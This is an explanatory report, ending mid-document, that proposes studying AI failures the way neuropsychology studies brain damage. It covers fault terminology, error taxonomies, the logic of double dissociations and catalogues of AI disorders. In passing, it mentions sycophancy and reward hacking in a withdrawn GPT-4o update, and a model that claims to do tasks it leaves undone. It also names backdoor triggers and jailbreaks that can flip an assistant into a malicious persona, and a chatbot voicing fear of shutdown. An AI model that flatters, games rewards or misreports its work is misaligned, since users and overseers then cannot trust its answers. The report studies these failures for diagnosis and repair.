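# AI pathology: studying the failures of AI systems as neuropsychology studies brain damage

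## What is AI pathology?

AI pathology is the systematic study of how and why artificial intelligence systems fail. Its proponents want researchers to record failures in a common form, classify them and trace their causes, partly to repair the systems and partly to learn how they work normally. They take the idea from neuropsychologists, who learned a good deal about how the mind is organised from patients whose brain damage had destroyed one ability and spared another.

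The discipline is still only a proposal, and its proponents have not agreed on a name. Jeong's *Model Medicine* (2026) sets out a full programme for diagnosing and treating AI models under that title. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers in Tokyo and New Delhi, covers similar ground under its own name. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models organise their abilities internally, uses the phrase "model pathology". "AI pathology" is an umbrella term for all of these.

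AI pathology is different from "AI psychosis", a press term for cases in which a chatbot user develops delusions, or existing delusions get worse, over long conversations. AI pathology covers the chatbot's readiness to agree with a delusion, but the delusion itself is a matter for psychiatry. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, doubt that AI psychosis is a new psychiatric category, since messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions all occur in disorders that psychiatrists already know. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a search of Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026, which found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. The researchers judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis, and that the chatbot had most often made an existing condition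 worse.

"AI pathology" can also refer to software that reads images of tissue slides. *What practicing pathologists and oncologists should know* reports that most of these tools detect, grade and classify tumours, as a human pathologist would. In this report, the term means the study of failures in AI systems themselves.

### How a language model works

Most of the systems studied in AI pathology are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, that turns numbers representing words into other numbers. The output depends on the network's weights, also called parameters, each of which sets how strongly one unit in the network affects another. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, and OpenAI has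 not published the figure for its more recent models.

Training sets the network's weights, which start as random values. The network receives a stretch of text with the next word missing and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of repetitions in the trillions and compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow.

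A second stage turns the text predictor into an assistant. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, or a program checks whether mathematics or code is correct. Further training then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kinds of answers more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, calls this stage post-training. It could plausibly cause problems, because people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

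After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The user's text passes through the layers, and each unit computes a value for that input, called its activation. Roughly, the weights store what the model learned in training, and the activations show how it is processing the current input. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

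Users rarely deal with a model on its own. A company combines it with other software into a product, as OpenAI did when it put GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The company, or a business that pays to use the model, usually adds instructions called a system prompt. The model receives this text along with the user's words, but the user often cannot see it. The system prompt may assign a role, list forbidden topics or set a tone. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory or access to files, and software that lets it plan a step, carry it out, take in the result and continue to the next step with little supervision.

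All of this affects behaviour, sometimes more than the weights do. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), which proposes a format for reports on single failures, describes experiments in which instructions alone overrode a model's default tendency to cooperate in a game. A failure report that names the model but omits the instructions may therefore be close to useless.

This also explains why the makers of a model cannot find the cause of an error by reading its code. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and can trace a wrong result to a faulty line. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with AI systems, where developers design a network that derives its decision rules from data. The code of a language model mostly describes how to multiply and add, and the same lines run whether the answer is right or wrong.

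Whatever makes the difference lies in the weights. Researchers who have them can print out every weight and record every activation. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, but notes that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Researchers can also alter the numbers and observe what changes, which is the field's closest equivalent to an experiment on a damaged brain.

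### Failure, fault, symptom and mechanism

Suppose a shop gives customers thirty days to return shoes. A customer asks the shop's chatbot how long she has, and it answers sixty days.

That answer is a failure. Yu and colleagues use the standard engineering definition, under which a failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. The symptom is what an observer sees go wrong, here a wrong number in a confident sentence. A fault is the defect or condition behind the failure, and an observer can't identify it from the sentence alone. The training text may have contained an old version of the shop's policy, the system instructions may demand a definite answer to every question, or the model may have looked the policy up, as it should, in a database that nobody had updated.

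The mechanism is the process that leads from the fault to the symptom. If the fault is in the instructions, the demand for a definite answer might make "I don't know" very improbable, so the model gives a number instead, and it gives sixty days because that is a common returns period in the training text. The shop's remedy depends on which explanation is correct. It could rewrite one line of instructions or refresh a database in an afternoon, while an error in the weights may require further training. A fault can also be present without causing symptoms, as the old policy is until somebody asks about returns.

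Jeong makes the same point about "hallucination", the usual word for false statements that a model presents as fact. Two models may both hallucinate, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions push it to answer however uncertain it is. Different symptoms can also share a cause. One model never asks what an ambiguous request means, and another promises to do a task but doesn't do it. Jeong suggests that both habits may come from training that rewarded the appearance of competence. If so, a catalogue arranged by symptom would wrongly group the first two models and separate the other two.

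Faults can occur in more places in an agent than in a model alone, and many of those places are outside the model. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 open-source agent projects, and recorded each fault's type, symptom and root cause separately. The most common root cause was data in a form that the receiving software could not accept (28.0%), followed by changes in other software that the project depended on (21.9%). These two causes, which both arise where one component connects to another, accounted for about half of the faults.

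That share probably does not hold for agents in general. The sample comes from developers' bug trackers, where a broken connection is much more likely to appear than a bad decision by the model. Also, 234 of the 385 faults come from frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. Still, the figure is a useful reminder that not every failure comes from the model's weights.

### What an average score leaves out

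Developers usually measure a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Two models could each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with one missing 20 questions scattered across the test and the other missing exactly the 20 that involve converting units. Their scores would be identical, but only the second model would have anything like the selective deficit that interests a neuropsychologist.

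Real models have uneven profiles, commonly called "jagged". A system does very well on some hard problems and fails on others that look easier. The Yale Review gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Subtracting them gives the wrong answer, 185. In 2025, all the models the Apple team tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems.

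Errors like this in 2025 models are a poor guide to what a model of late 2026 will miss, but they illustrate how abilities are linked differently in language models than in people. A person who can do university mathematics can be trusted to count fruit. Examiners of people rely on that sort of inference all the time, but with a language model they have to test the counting separately.

A system can reach a correct answer for the wrong reason, and that answer still raises its accuracy score. The Yale Review also describes a 2018 study of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers often lay beside malignant lesions in the training images.

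Some researchers have therefore begun to sort the errors instead of counting them. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sampled about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 sets of questions. A language model compared each wrong answer with correct answers by other models and with a reference answer, if there was one, and gave the first major mistake a short label. It then grouped the labels into 17 categories. The second most common was leaving out something the question required, an error that researchers had hardly discussed. The mix of errors also differed between models and between model families.

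By the definitions above, most of these categories are closer to symptoms than causes, though the paper presents them as reasons why models fail. "Computation error", for example, describes what is wrong with the written answer, but not what in the model, or around it, produced the mistake. Still, doctors also start with symptoms, and a sorted list of them is far more useful than a percentage.

Anyone who sorts a few thousand errors in enough different ways will find clusters by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) introduces a check called JANUS, which accepts a pattern only if the difference in error rates passes a threshold set with decoys and appears again in examples held back from the first search. At the study's sample sizes, JANUS rarely confirmed real patterns in which errors were 5 to 15 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. A deficit would have to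 be large, or the data plentiful, for this method to establish it.

### The three tasks, and the state of the field

The programme comes down to cataloguing failures, analysing them and getting access to the evidence.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse false statements. Jeong recounts that observers agreed something had gone wrong but described it variously as sycophancy, an alignment failure, reward hacking (earning the training reward without doing what the developers intended) or over-optimisation. No one could tell from these labels whether another company's model had a milder form of the same condition, which shows why a catalogue would be useful. A catalogue needs reports that record the same things each time and categories that different people apply in the same way.

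Analysis means working out the mechanism behind a symptom. Jeong likens the engineer to a physician who cannot see a patient's liver and has to work from outward signs, tests and the response to treatment. Benchmark builders have started to adopt this approach. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) includes a checklist for them, with steps to examine common failures and find out whether something other than the ability under test explains them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and borrows the clinical categories for language loss after brain injury, because standard measures show that a model is getting worse but not what kind of deficit it has.

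Getting access to models is the least scientific of the three tasks and may be the hardest. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders examine and alter these "open-weight" models. Others offer their models only as a service. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which adapts the meetings where surgeons review deaths and complications, points out that an investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure later, because it may depend on hidden instructions, settings or a version that the vendor has since updated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers also have commercial reasons to keep such details private.

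The people who might do this work do not yet form one profession. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes that neuropsychologists and the researchers who study the insides of models have so far worked mostly separately. The field has no journal of its own, and its papers are scattered across computer science, software engineering and medicine.

The field also has no settled standard for proving that a model has a particular disorder. Jeong proposes a four-level scale of evidence, in which the third level requires a controlled experiment and the fourth requires an independent replication. Of the 20 cases in Jeong's collection, one reaches the third level and none reaches the fourth.

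## How did neuropsychology turn brain damage into knowledge of the mind?

Neuropsychologists have argued for more than 150 years about what they can infer about the mind from brain damage. Much of the argument has concerned aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, because some people with severe aphasia still seem to think clearly.

### From Broca's patients to a diagram of language

Until the end of the eighteenth century, scientists believed that the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, took part in every mental function. In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca presented the first contrary evidence that his colleagues took seriously. Tremblay and Brambati recount in *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language* (2024) that Broca's patient Leborgne could say only "tan", and that an autopsy found damage in a fold of his frontal lobe. A second patient, Lelong,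 could say only a handful of words and also had damage in the front of the brain. Both men still understood speech and their intelligence seemed intact, so the damage had apparently removed something specific to speaking. By 1865 Broca had seen enough similar cases to conclude that the left hemisphere was responsible for language.

The German physician Carl Wernicke described the opposite problem in 1874. His patients could talk but did not understand what they heard. He reported ten cases, but according to *Language and language disorders* (2019), the idea of a comprehension area came from one of them, a 75-year-old woman who understood so little that some people thought she was deaf. Her autopsy showed a single area of damage, in the upper part of the left temporal lobe. Wernicke proposed that this area handled the sounds of words, that Broca's area handled speaking, and that a bundle of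 fibres joined the two.

In 1885 Ludwig Lichtheim turned this into a diagram with a third centre, for concepts, which he did not assign to a place in the brain. Neurologists could use the diagram to reason about patients nobody had yet explained. If an injury cuts the path from the sound centre to the speech centre but spares both centres, the patient should understand and speak fairly well but have trouble repeating a sentence. Neurologists call this conduction aphasia. Neuropsychologists still work in much the same way. They record which abilities patients lose and keep, propose a set of parts that a healthy mind would need, and check whether damage to those parts would produce the patterns they recorded.

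Broca's account of the anatomy has held up less well. He examined only the surface of Leborgne's brain. Modern scans of the preserved brain, which *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (2015) reviews, show that the damage ran deep into the fibres connecting distant language regions. Broca's critics also had patients with halting speech but no damage to Broca's area. The diagnosis of Broca's aphasia itself covers several problems. *The neuroanatomy of Broca's aphasia* (2025) describes people who struggle to find words, build sentences and articulate difficult sounds.

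A researcher can therefore be right that speaking and understanding are separate abilities but wrong about where in the brain they are. From the 1960s, a group of psychologists focused on working out what parts the mind has and treated the location of the damage as secondary. They called this work cognitive neuropsychology.

### Why one patient is not enough

Neuropsychologists use three patterns of impairment to infer how the mind is organised. In an association, a patient fails two tasks. This is weak evidence that both tasks use the same part of the mind, because two separate parts may be neighbours in the brain and one stroke can destroy both. In a dissociation, a patient fails one task and does the other normally. A double dissociation requires a second patient with the opposite pattern.

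The scores below are invented. Each is a percentage of items correct.

| | Naming pictures | Understanding sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 95 | 95 |
| Patient A | 40 | 92 |
| Patient B | 93 | 45 |
| Patient C | 60 | 80 |
| Patient D | 30 | 20 |

Patient A's case suggests that naming and understanding depend on different parts of the mind, but it doesn't prove this, because naming may just be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this possibility to a person with a bad knee who can walk normally but not run, even though walking also uses the knee.

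Patient B rules this explanation out, because different amounts of damage to one system cannot produce both patients. If one system handled both understanding and naming, and losing more of it never improved either, then Patient A, who understands far better than Patient B, must have more of it left. Patient A should then be at least as good at naming, but scores much worse (40 against 93).

Damage to a single system could explain the scores of patients C and D, even though they look like another double dissociation, with C better at understanding than naming and D better at naming than understanding. C beats D on both tasks, so C's damage could be mild and D's severe, provided that understanding survives mild damage and then collapses while naming declines steadily. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice identified this problem and called it a resource artefact. Davies concludes in *Double Dissociation*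 (2010) that researchers have to compare the patients with each other on each task, as well as comparing each patient's two scores.

The best-known real pair of patients comes from research on memory. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, because HM could have lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied KF, who had a severe head injury. KF could recall only the first of two spoken digits, yet learned new material at a normal rate. When Warrington first described the case, Shallice told her it was "theoretically impossible". The case conflicted with the leading theory, and psychologists moved towards models with a second route into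 long-term memory.

KF alone shows only a single dissociation, but the case did more to change the theory than HM's did because KF had a specific pattern that the theory ruled out. The patient GR was similar evidence against theories of reading in which a reader must turn print into sound before getting at its meaning. GR read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman", so he had reached something close to the meaning without the sound.

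### Can people reason without language?

The same logic applies to the old question of whether thought depends on language. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) describes two people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had destroyed much of the left hemisphere's language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and in writing S.A. named 24 of 60 and P.R. named 2. The language network is active in healthy people during a wordless task about events, but these two patients could do such a task without most of the network. Brain scans of healthy people can't show that the task doesn't require the network, because a region may be active during a task without being necessary for it.

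Other researchers have found that aphasia and poor reasoning tend to occur together. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (2021) reviews studies by Baldo and coworkers in which stroke patients with aphasia did worse on visual puzzles, especially those that required working out relations between shapes rather than just matching a pattern. The weakness of this evidence, as with any association, is that the strokes may have damaged language and reasoning separately.

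*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) raises a better objection. It argues that the famous patients who reason well have mostly lost grammar but can still match words to pictures, so they may have kept some inner speech. Patients who fail to match even single words to pictures do badly on the reasoning tests. The objection applies to S.A. and P.R., who both scored well at word–picture matching.

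*Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* (2017) reports on 17 patients with global aphasia, the most severe kind. Some had almost normal attention, memory and nonverbal intelligence, while others were too impaired for therapy, and the difference was not related to how well they understood speech. These results suggest that people can lose grammar and nearly all their speech and still handle some kinds of nonverbal reasoning. It is still unknown whether anyone could reason with no language at all, including inner speech, and the patients who could settle the question are rare.

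### Testing one patient against ten healthy people

All of this depends on deciding when a score is abnormal. A neuropsychologist with one unusual patient often has only about ten healthy people, called controls, for comparison. Researchers used to calculate how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) the patient fell below the controls' average, then use a normal curve to estimate how rare that score was. But a small sample usually underestimates how much healthy people vary, so too many patients looked abnormal.

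Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, set out the correction that John Crawford and David Howell brought into neuropsychology in 1998. It treats the patient as a second sample with one member:

t = (x − mean) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, and the mean and standard deviation s are those of the n controls. The result follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal curve but has fatter tails when n is small.

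If 10 controls average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and a patient scores 36, then t is (36 − 50) / (5 × √1.1), or about −2.67, with 9 degrees of freedom. The one-tailed probability is about 0.013, so an estimated 1 in 80 healthy people would score lower than the patient. The old method gives −14 / 5 = −2.8, and an estimate of about 1 in 390. The patient has a deficit by either method, but the old one makes it look about five times rarer than the data justify.

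Establishing a dissociation takes another step. Say the same patient scores 44 on a second task for which the controls have the same average and spread. On its own, 44 is unremarkable (t is about −1.14). It is tempting to announce that the patient has lost one ability and kept the other. The researcher still has to test whether the gap between the two scores is unusual:

t = ((x₁ − mean₁) − (x₂ − mean₂)) / √((s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂r) × (n + 1) / n)

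The new term, r, is the correlation between the two tasks among the controls. If r is 0.6, the gap of 8 points gives a t of about −1.71, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Many healthy people have gaps nearly that large. So the patient has a deficit on one task, but the test hasn't shown a dissociation. This version of the test requires both tasks to use the same scale. When they don't, researchers use a more complicated version, which produces too many false positives for patients with very low scores on both tasks.

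These tests also miss many impairments. With the ten controls above, any score of 41 or more counts as normal, even though the average healthy person scores 50. An ability reported as "spared" in a published case may therefore be impaired, but not enough for the test to detect.

### Single cases, groups and shared assumptions

To draw conclusions about the healthy mind from a patient's scores, researchers have to make several assumptions, which *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017) lists. They assume that the mind consists of partly independent components, and that local brain damage can impair one component and spare others. They also assume that people share roughly the same arrangement of components, which is known as universality. Without universality, HM and KF could simply have had differently organised memories before they were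 injured, and there would be no single theory for the two cases to test. AI models may not share an arrangement of components.

Finally, damage must remove or weaken parts of the system without creating new ones. Max Coltheart called this subtractivity. Alfonso Caramazza called much the same idea transparency, because the patient's symptoms then reflect the normal system minus whatever the injury took away. If the remaining parts reorganised into a new kind of mind, researchers studying the patient's errors would learn about that mind and not about anyone else's.

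Brains change after a stroke, which is a bigger problem for claims about where a function is located than for subtractivity. When a stroke destroys the left-hemisphere region that readers use to recognise words, the matching region on the right often becomes more active. Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that the old function may have moved, or the patient may now rely on a weaker route that was there all along. The extra activity may also get in the way, since in one study suppressing it with magnetic stimulation improved patients' speech. But patients who recover and then have a second stroke on the right side can lose the recovered ability. None of these findings shows a new mental component, which is what would contradict subtractivity. However, a function that has moved will mislead anyone trying to find where it normally sits.

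In the 1980s, Caramazza argued from these assumptions that researchers should study patients one at a time and look for a theory of the normal mind that can account for each of them. He accepted averaging healthy people, because their minds share an arrangement. But he held that averaging patients is legitimate only if their injuries have damaged the same component in the same way, which a shared diagnosis doesn't guarantee. For example, averaging the invented patients A and B above gives a naming score of about 67 and an understanding score of about 69, which describes someone moderately bad at both and unlike either patient.

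In the mid-twentieth century, many neuropsychologists had switched from studying single patients to studying groups, for good reasons. A single patient may be atypical, and researchers choose which patients to write up. Case-series researchers try to avoid both problems by giving the same tests to many patients, keeping every individual score, and looking for relationships across the whole sample, such as whether patients who are worse at naming are also worse at understanding.

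I think the quarrel is partly about which question to ask. A single well-tested patient can refute a theory, as KF did, but it takes many patients to learn how common a pattern is or how performance usually falls as damage increases.

### Mapping lesions across many patients

Brain scanning let case-series researchers return to Broca's question about location with hundreds of patients. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, lesion-symptom mapping. Researchers outline each patient's damage on a scan and divide the brain into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they test whether patients with damage there score differently from patients without it. They then correct for having run thousands of tests and for lesion size, because people with larger lesions do worse at most things. The voxels where scores still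 differ after these corrections form a map of where damage is associated with the deficit.

The layout of blood vessels biases maps that link brain damage to symptoms. A stroke kills the tissue that a blocked artery supplied, so neighbouring voxels tend to be damaged together, and a voxel that plays no part in an ability can seem to matter because it is often damaged along with one that does. If two regions are always damaged together, studying more patients won't separate their effects. Functions that depend on several regions cause a different problem. A patient who has lost such a function through damage to one region has the other regions intact, and so counts as evidence against the involvement of each. Newer methods reduce these problems, but don't remove them, by analysing many regions at once or mapping damage to the fibres between regions.

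The method can also mislead researchers if they conclude that damage improved an ability because it is associated with better scores. In a study of language after stroke, every patient has a lesion somewhere, and those with right-hemisphere damage will tend to score better than the others because their lesions happen to have missed the language regions.

In 2026 researchers disagreed over an extension called lesion network mapping, which tries to explain why injuries in different places can cause the same condition. The Transmitter's *methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* explains that researchers take a map of connections from healthy people, look up the network that each patient's lesion would disrupt, and combine the results. Martijn van den Heuvel's team at VU Amsterdam reanalysed data from several such studies and found that the method kept returning much the same network,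 even for randomly generated lesions. Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, disagrees. He told The Transmitter that he had tried to make it fail with strict statistical tests and that the results stayed specific to each condition. Whoever is right, random lesions are an easy control to run, and a lesion study in a brain or a language model is hard to trust without them.

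### Plaut's network and the limits of the inference

In 1995 David Plaut showed that damage to a small neural network that read words could produce a double dissociation, even though the network had no separate modules for the two abilities involved. This simulation was awkward for cognitive neuropsychology, which had often treated double dissociations as evidence of separate modules.

The abilities were reading concrete words, such as "cup", and reading abstract ones, such as "loss". Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), cites two real patients who differed on these. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The obvious explanation is that the mind has a separate part for each kind of word.

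Plaut's network had learned 40 words. It passed the letters of a word through a layer of intermediate units to 98 units that stood for features of meaning. "Clean-up" units then moved a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Every word used both the connections from the letters and the connections to the clean-up units, but concrete words, which had more features, relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the connections from the letters. Cutting connections from the letters therefore mostly harmed abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed concrete words.

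Malharin and colleagues repeated the exercise with a simpler network with no intermediate layer. They trained ten copies from different starting points, made ten duplicates of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random to create 100 simulated patients. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually caused more trouble with abstract words, but at every level of damage some simulated patients had more trouble with concrete words. So the same kind of damage in the same place produced both halves of a double dissociation.

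Their definition was lenient, since it set no minimum size for the difference between the two kinds of word. With 100 random injuries, some scatter in both directions is expected. But Juola and Plunkett make a similar objection to double dissociations in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000). In their single-mechanism network, apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists write up striking patients rather than a random sample, and those patients may come from the tails too.

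Bullinaria offers a partial defence. He thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about the word "module", because the two damaged sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, whether or not the sites are called modules. He also warns that in a small network a single unit can matter so much that it behaves like a module. When he and Nick Chater enlarged their networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones. Yet Bullinaria's own simulations, in which networks learned abstract patterns of ones and zeros, also produced a strong double dissociation without modules. It was between irregular patterns, protected by appearing often in training, and rare patterns, protected by being regular.

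The effects of damage to a network can depend as much on what it has learned as on how it is built. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) re-ran a well-known model of knowledge about animals and artefacts. Cutting connections impaired the naming of both categories when the model was trained on one set of items, but the same damage impaired artefacts more when it was trained on an earlier set. A researcher who saw only the damaged network's errors could easily have mistaken a property of the training items for a property of the architecture.

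Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise without separate modules, but denies that this undermines neuropsychology. In his view, neuropsychologists infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and never needed a rule by which a double dissociation logically entails separate modules. A new simulation gives them another explanation to consider. In an example he borrows from Shallice, one patient is blind in one part of the visual field and another patient is blind in a different part. This is a double dissociation, but nobody concludes that each patch of the visual field has its own module, because a better explanation is available.

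This seems to be how the inference should work, but people have sometimes treated it as closer to proof. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, wrote that "conclusive proof" required one, and Shallice admitted that explanations in terms of separate subsystems had come to be treated almost as logical deductions.

If the inference is a comparison of explanations, other evidence can change the conclusion. Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists dropped that requirement, but Davies argues that the location of damage can still help to decide between theories of the mind. Damage at a given site should keep producing the same deficit if the opposite deficits come from separate parts, but should sometimes produce one and sometimes the other if they arise by chance. A neurologist has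 to wait for enough similar strokes to test this, whereas a researcher with a network's weights can repeat the lesion a thousand times.

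## What have researchers proposed, and how would they classify AI failures?

The early proposals for studying AI failures drew mostly on psychiatry and safety engineering, and only one used reasoning much like a neuropsychologist's. More recent authors have written catalogues of AI disorders, but they disagree about whether to group failures by how they look or by what causes them.

### From psychiatry to fingerprints

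In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed viewing harmful behaviour in AI as a psychological disorder. They worried that AI systems were becoming too complex for engineers to predict everything they might do. Human behaviour is also too complex to predict fully, but psychiatrists can still diagnose and treat some of its disorders. The paper's main example was the reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Such an agent could develop something like an addiction if a habit kept earning high rewards while defeating the agent's long-term objective. A run of extremely negative rewards might leave it with something like depression.

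They wanted researchers to build mathematical models of these disorders, learn to detect them, and compile an AI counterpart to the DSM, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Treatment could involve retraining the agent in controlled scenarios, modelled on behaviour therapy, or adjusting its reward signal from outside, which they compared to medication. They warned that deleting harmful experiences from an agent's memory might make its behaviour worse. The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiments. However, they called for a catalogue of "experimentally verified disorders", and later catalogues have mostly not met that standard.

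Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, borrowed from safety engineering instead. They coded dozens of reported incidents by who was harmed and how, how intentional the harm was, how easily it could have been prevented, and when in the product's life the problem was introduced. In one incident, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software dismissed her as a false alarm, because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. They coded the death as physical harm to an individual that was negligent and preventable with some difficulty, and the problem as introduced during testing.

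A company could use that code to decide which of its teams should have caught the problem, but the code contains almost nothing about how the software works. The scheme also covers some events that are not failures in the sense used here, such as Chinese software removing mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre from social media, as its owners wanted. The authors concede that their judgements about intention and preventability are partly subjective, and they don't recommend repairs.

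Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, borrowed a way of explaining disorders rather than a list of them. Computational psychiatrists explain mental illness by analysing the problems that a mind has to solve in a complex and uncertain world. Schulz and Dayan asked how far this approach could also explain the flaws of machines that face the same world. They concentrated on the advantages and disadvantages of adapting to an environment, and on heuristics, or rules of thumb, which they consider both dangerous and necessary. On this view, a flaw can come from something useful, because a shortcut that works in most situations will fail in some.

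The proposal closest to neuropsychology came from Sinapayen (2021), in *Perspective*. Planes and birds both fly, but they do it differently, so success at a task doesn't reveal much about how a system works. Sinapayen suggested using the boundary between what a system can and can't do as a fingerprint to compare systems made of different materials. Image-recognition networks had matched or beaten people on some tests, but a small, deliberate change to a photograph of a dog could make a network misclassify it when a person would still see a dog. The network and the person therefore probably recognised dogs differently. But some visual illusions that fool people also fooled a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, which Sinapayen took as a sign that human illusions may come from the brain's own predictions.

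Different responses to the same picture are better evidence than a shared mistake, because they show that the systems differ somewhere, whereas two systems can make the same mistake for unrelated reasons. A convincing fingerprint would need many shared failures, along with shared successes on similar cases. Sinapayen did not try to classify failures.

### Two manuals of AI disorders

Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) is close to the catalogue that Behzadan and colleagues had asked for, but its entries were not established by experiment. It describes 32 dysfunctions along seven axes, each with diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human analogue and possible remedies. Watson and Hessami began with failures known from the research literature, looked for recurring patterns in publicly reported incidents, and used human psychopathology to arrange the results. They stress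 that they use psychiatric terms as analogies and do not claim that machines suffer from mental illness. A behaviour counts as a dysfunction only if it is persistent, significantly harms the system's function or alignment, and has a plausible cause specific to AI.

| Axis | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Knowing | Synthetic Confabulation: plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucination |
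| Cognitive | Reasoning | Obsessive-Computational Disorder: useless, repetitive loops of reasoning |
| Alignment | Following human intent | Parasitic Hyperempathy: the user's comfort comes before accuracy |
| Ontological | Self-description | Hallucination of Origin: an invented life history |
| Tool and Interface | Acting on the outside world | Tool–Interface Decontextualization: context goes missing when the system calls a tool |
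| Memetic | Resisting harmful ideas | Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome: chatbot and user reinforce a shared delusion |
| Revaluation | Keeping to its values | Terminal Value Rebinding: the meaning of a goal gradually shifts |

Watson and Hessami rate the last two axes as the most dangerous, though these are also among the more speculative. They expect the full range of Revaluation dysfunctions mainly in hypothetical systems with far more autonomy than those of 2025.

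The scheme classifies a failure by the behaviour it produces. In Personality Inversion, for example, a helpful assistant switches to a malicious persona. An attacker might cause this by planting a hidden trigger during training, or a user might cause it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's restrictions. Both cases would receive the same diagnosis, so people who can see only the model's output can use the scheme.

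Some of the names describe much more than the output, however. In 2022, Google's chatbot LaMDA produced text saying that it was afraid of being turned off. *Psychopathia Machinalis* has a category for this called Existential Anxiety. But observers saw only a sentence about fear, which a model trained on human writing could produce for many reasons.

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* offers a second manual, called DSA-1 in imitation of the DSM. It has 45 disorders in nine chapters, each covering a function such as perception, memory or ethics. Every disorder has a code, criteria, measures, treatments and a prognosis, and each chapter has a simple diagnostic flowchart. In one sample case, ChatGPT falsely described a man as a murderer and mixed in true details of his life. The manual classifies this as hallucination disorder, with a severity grade of four. It also separates several disorders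 that people commonly call hallucination, including memory errors, misread prompts and poor document retrieval.

Besides cataloguing disorders, DSA-1 proposes routine "health checks" before a system's release and, eventually, clinics for AI. It also proposes recording how common and how severe each disorder is, so that a regulator could compare risks.

The manual's authors admit that it is a rough draft. They produced it by hand from several drafts written with the help of language models, and no panel of experts agreed on the result. The cases are skewed towards well-publicised, English-language incidents involving language models. For some disorders, the symptoms and the formal criteria are not yet properly separate. This is a serious problem because an engineer learns nothing new from a diagnosis whose criteria only repeat the complaint.

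The authors grouped failures by "shared symptoms or causes", so two failures in one category may share a cause or only look similar.

### Core and Shell

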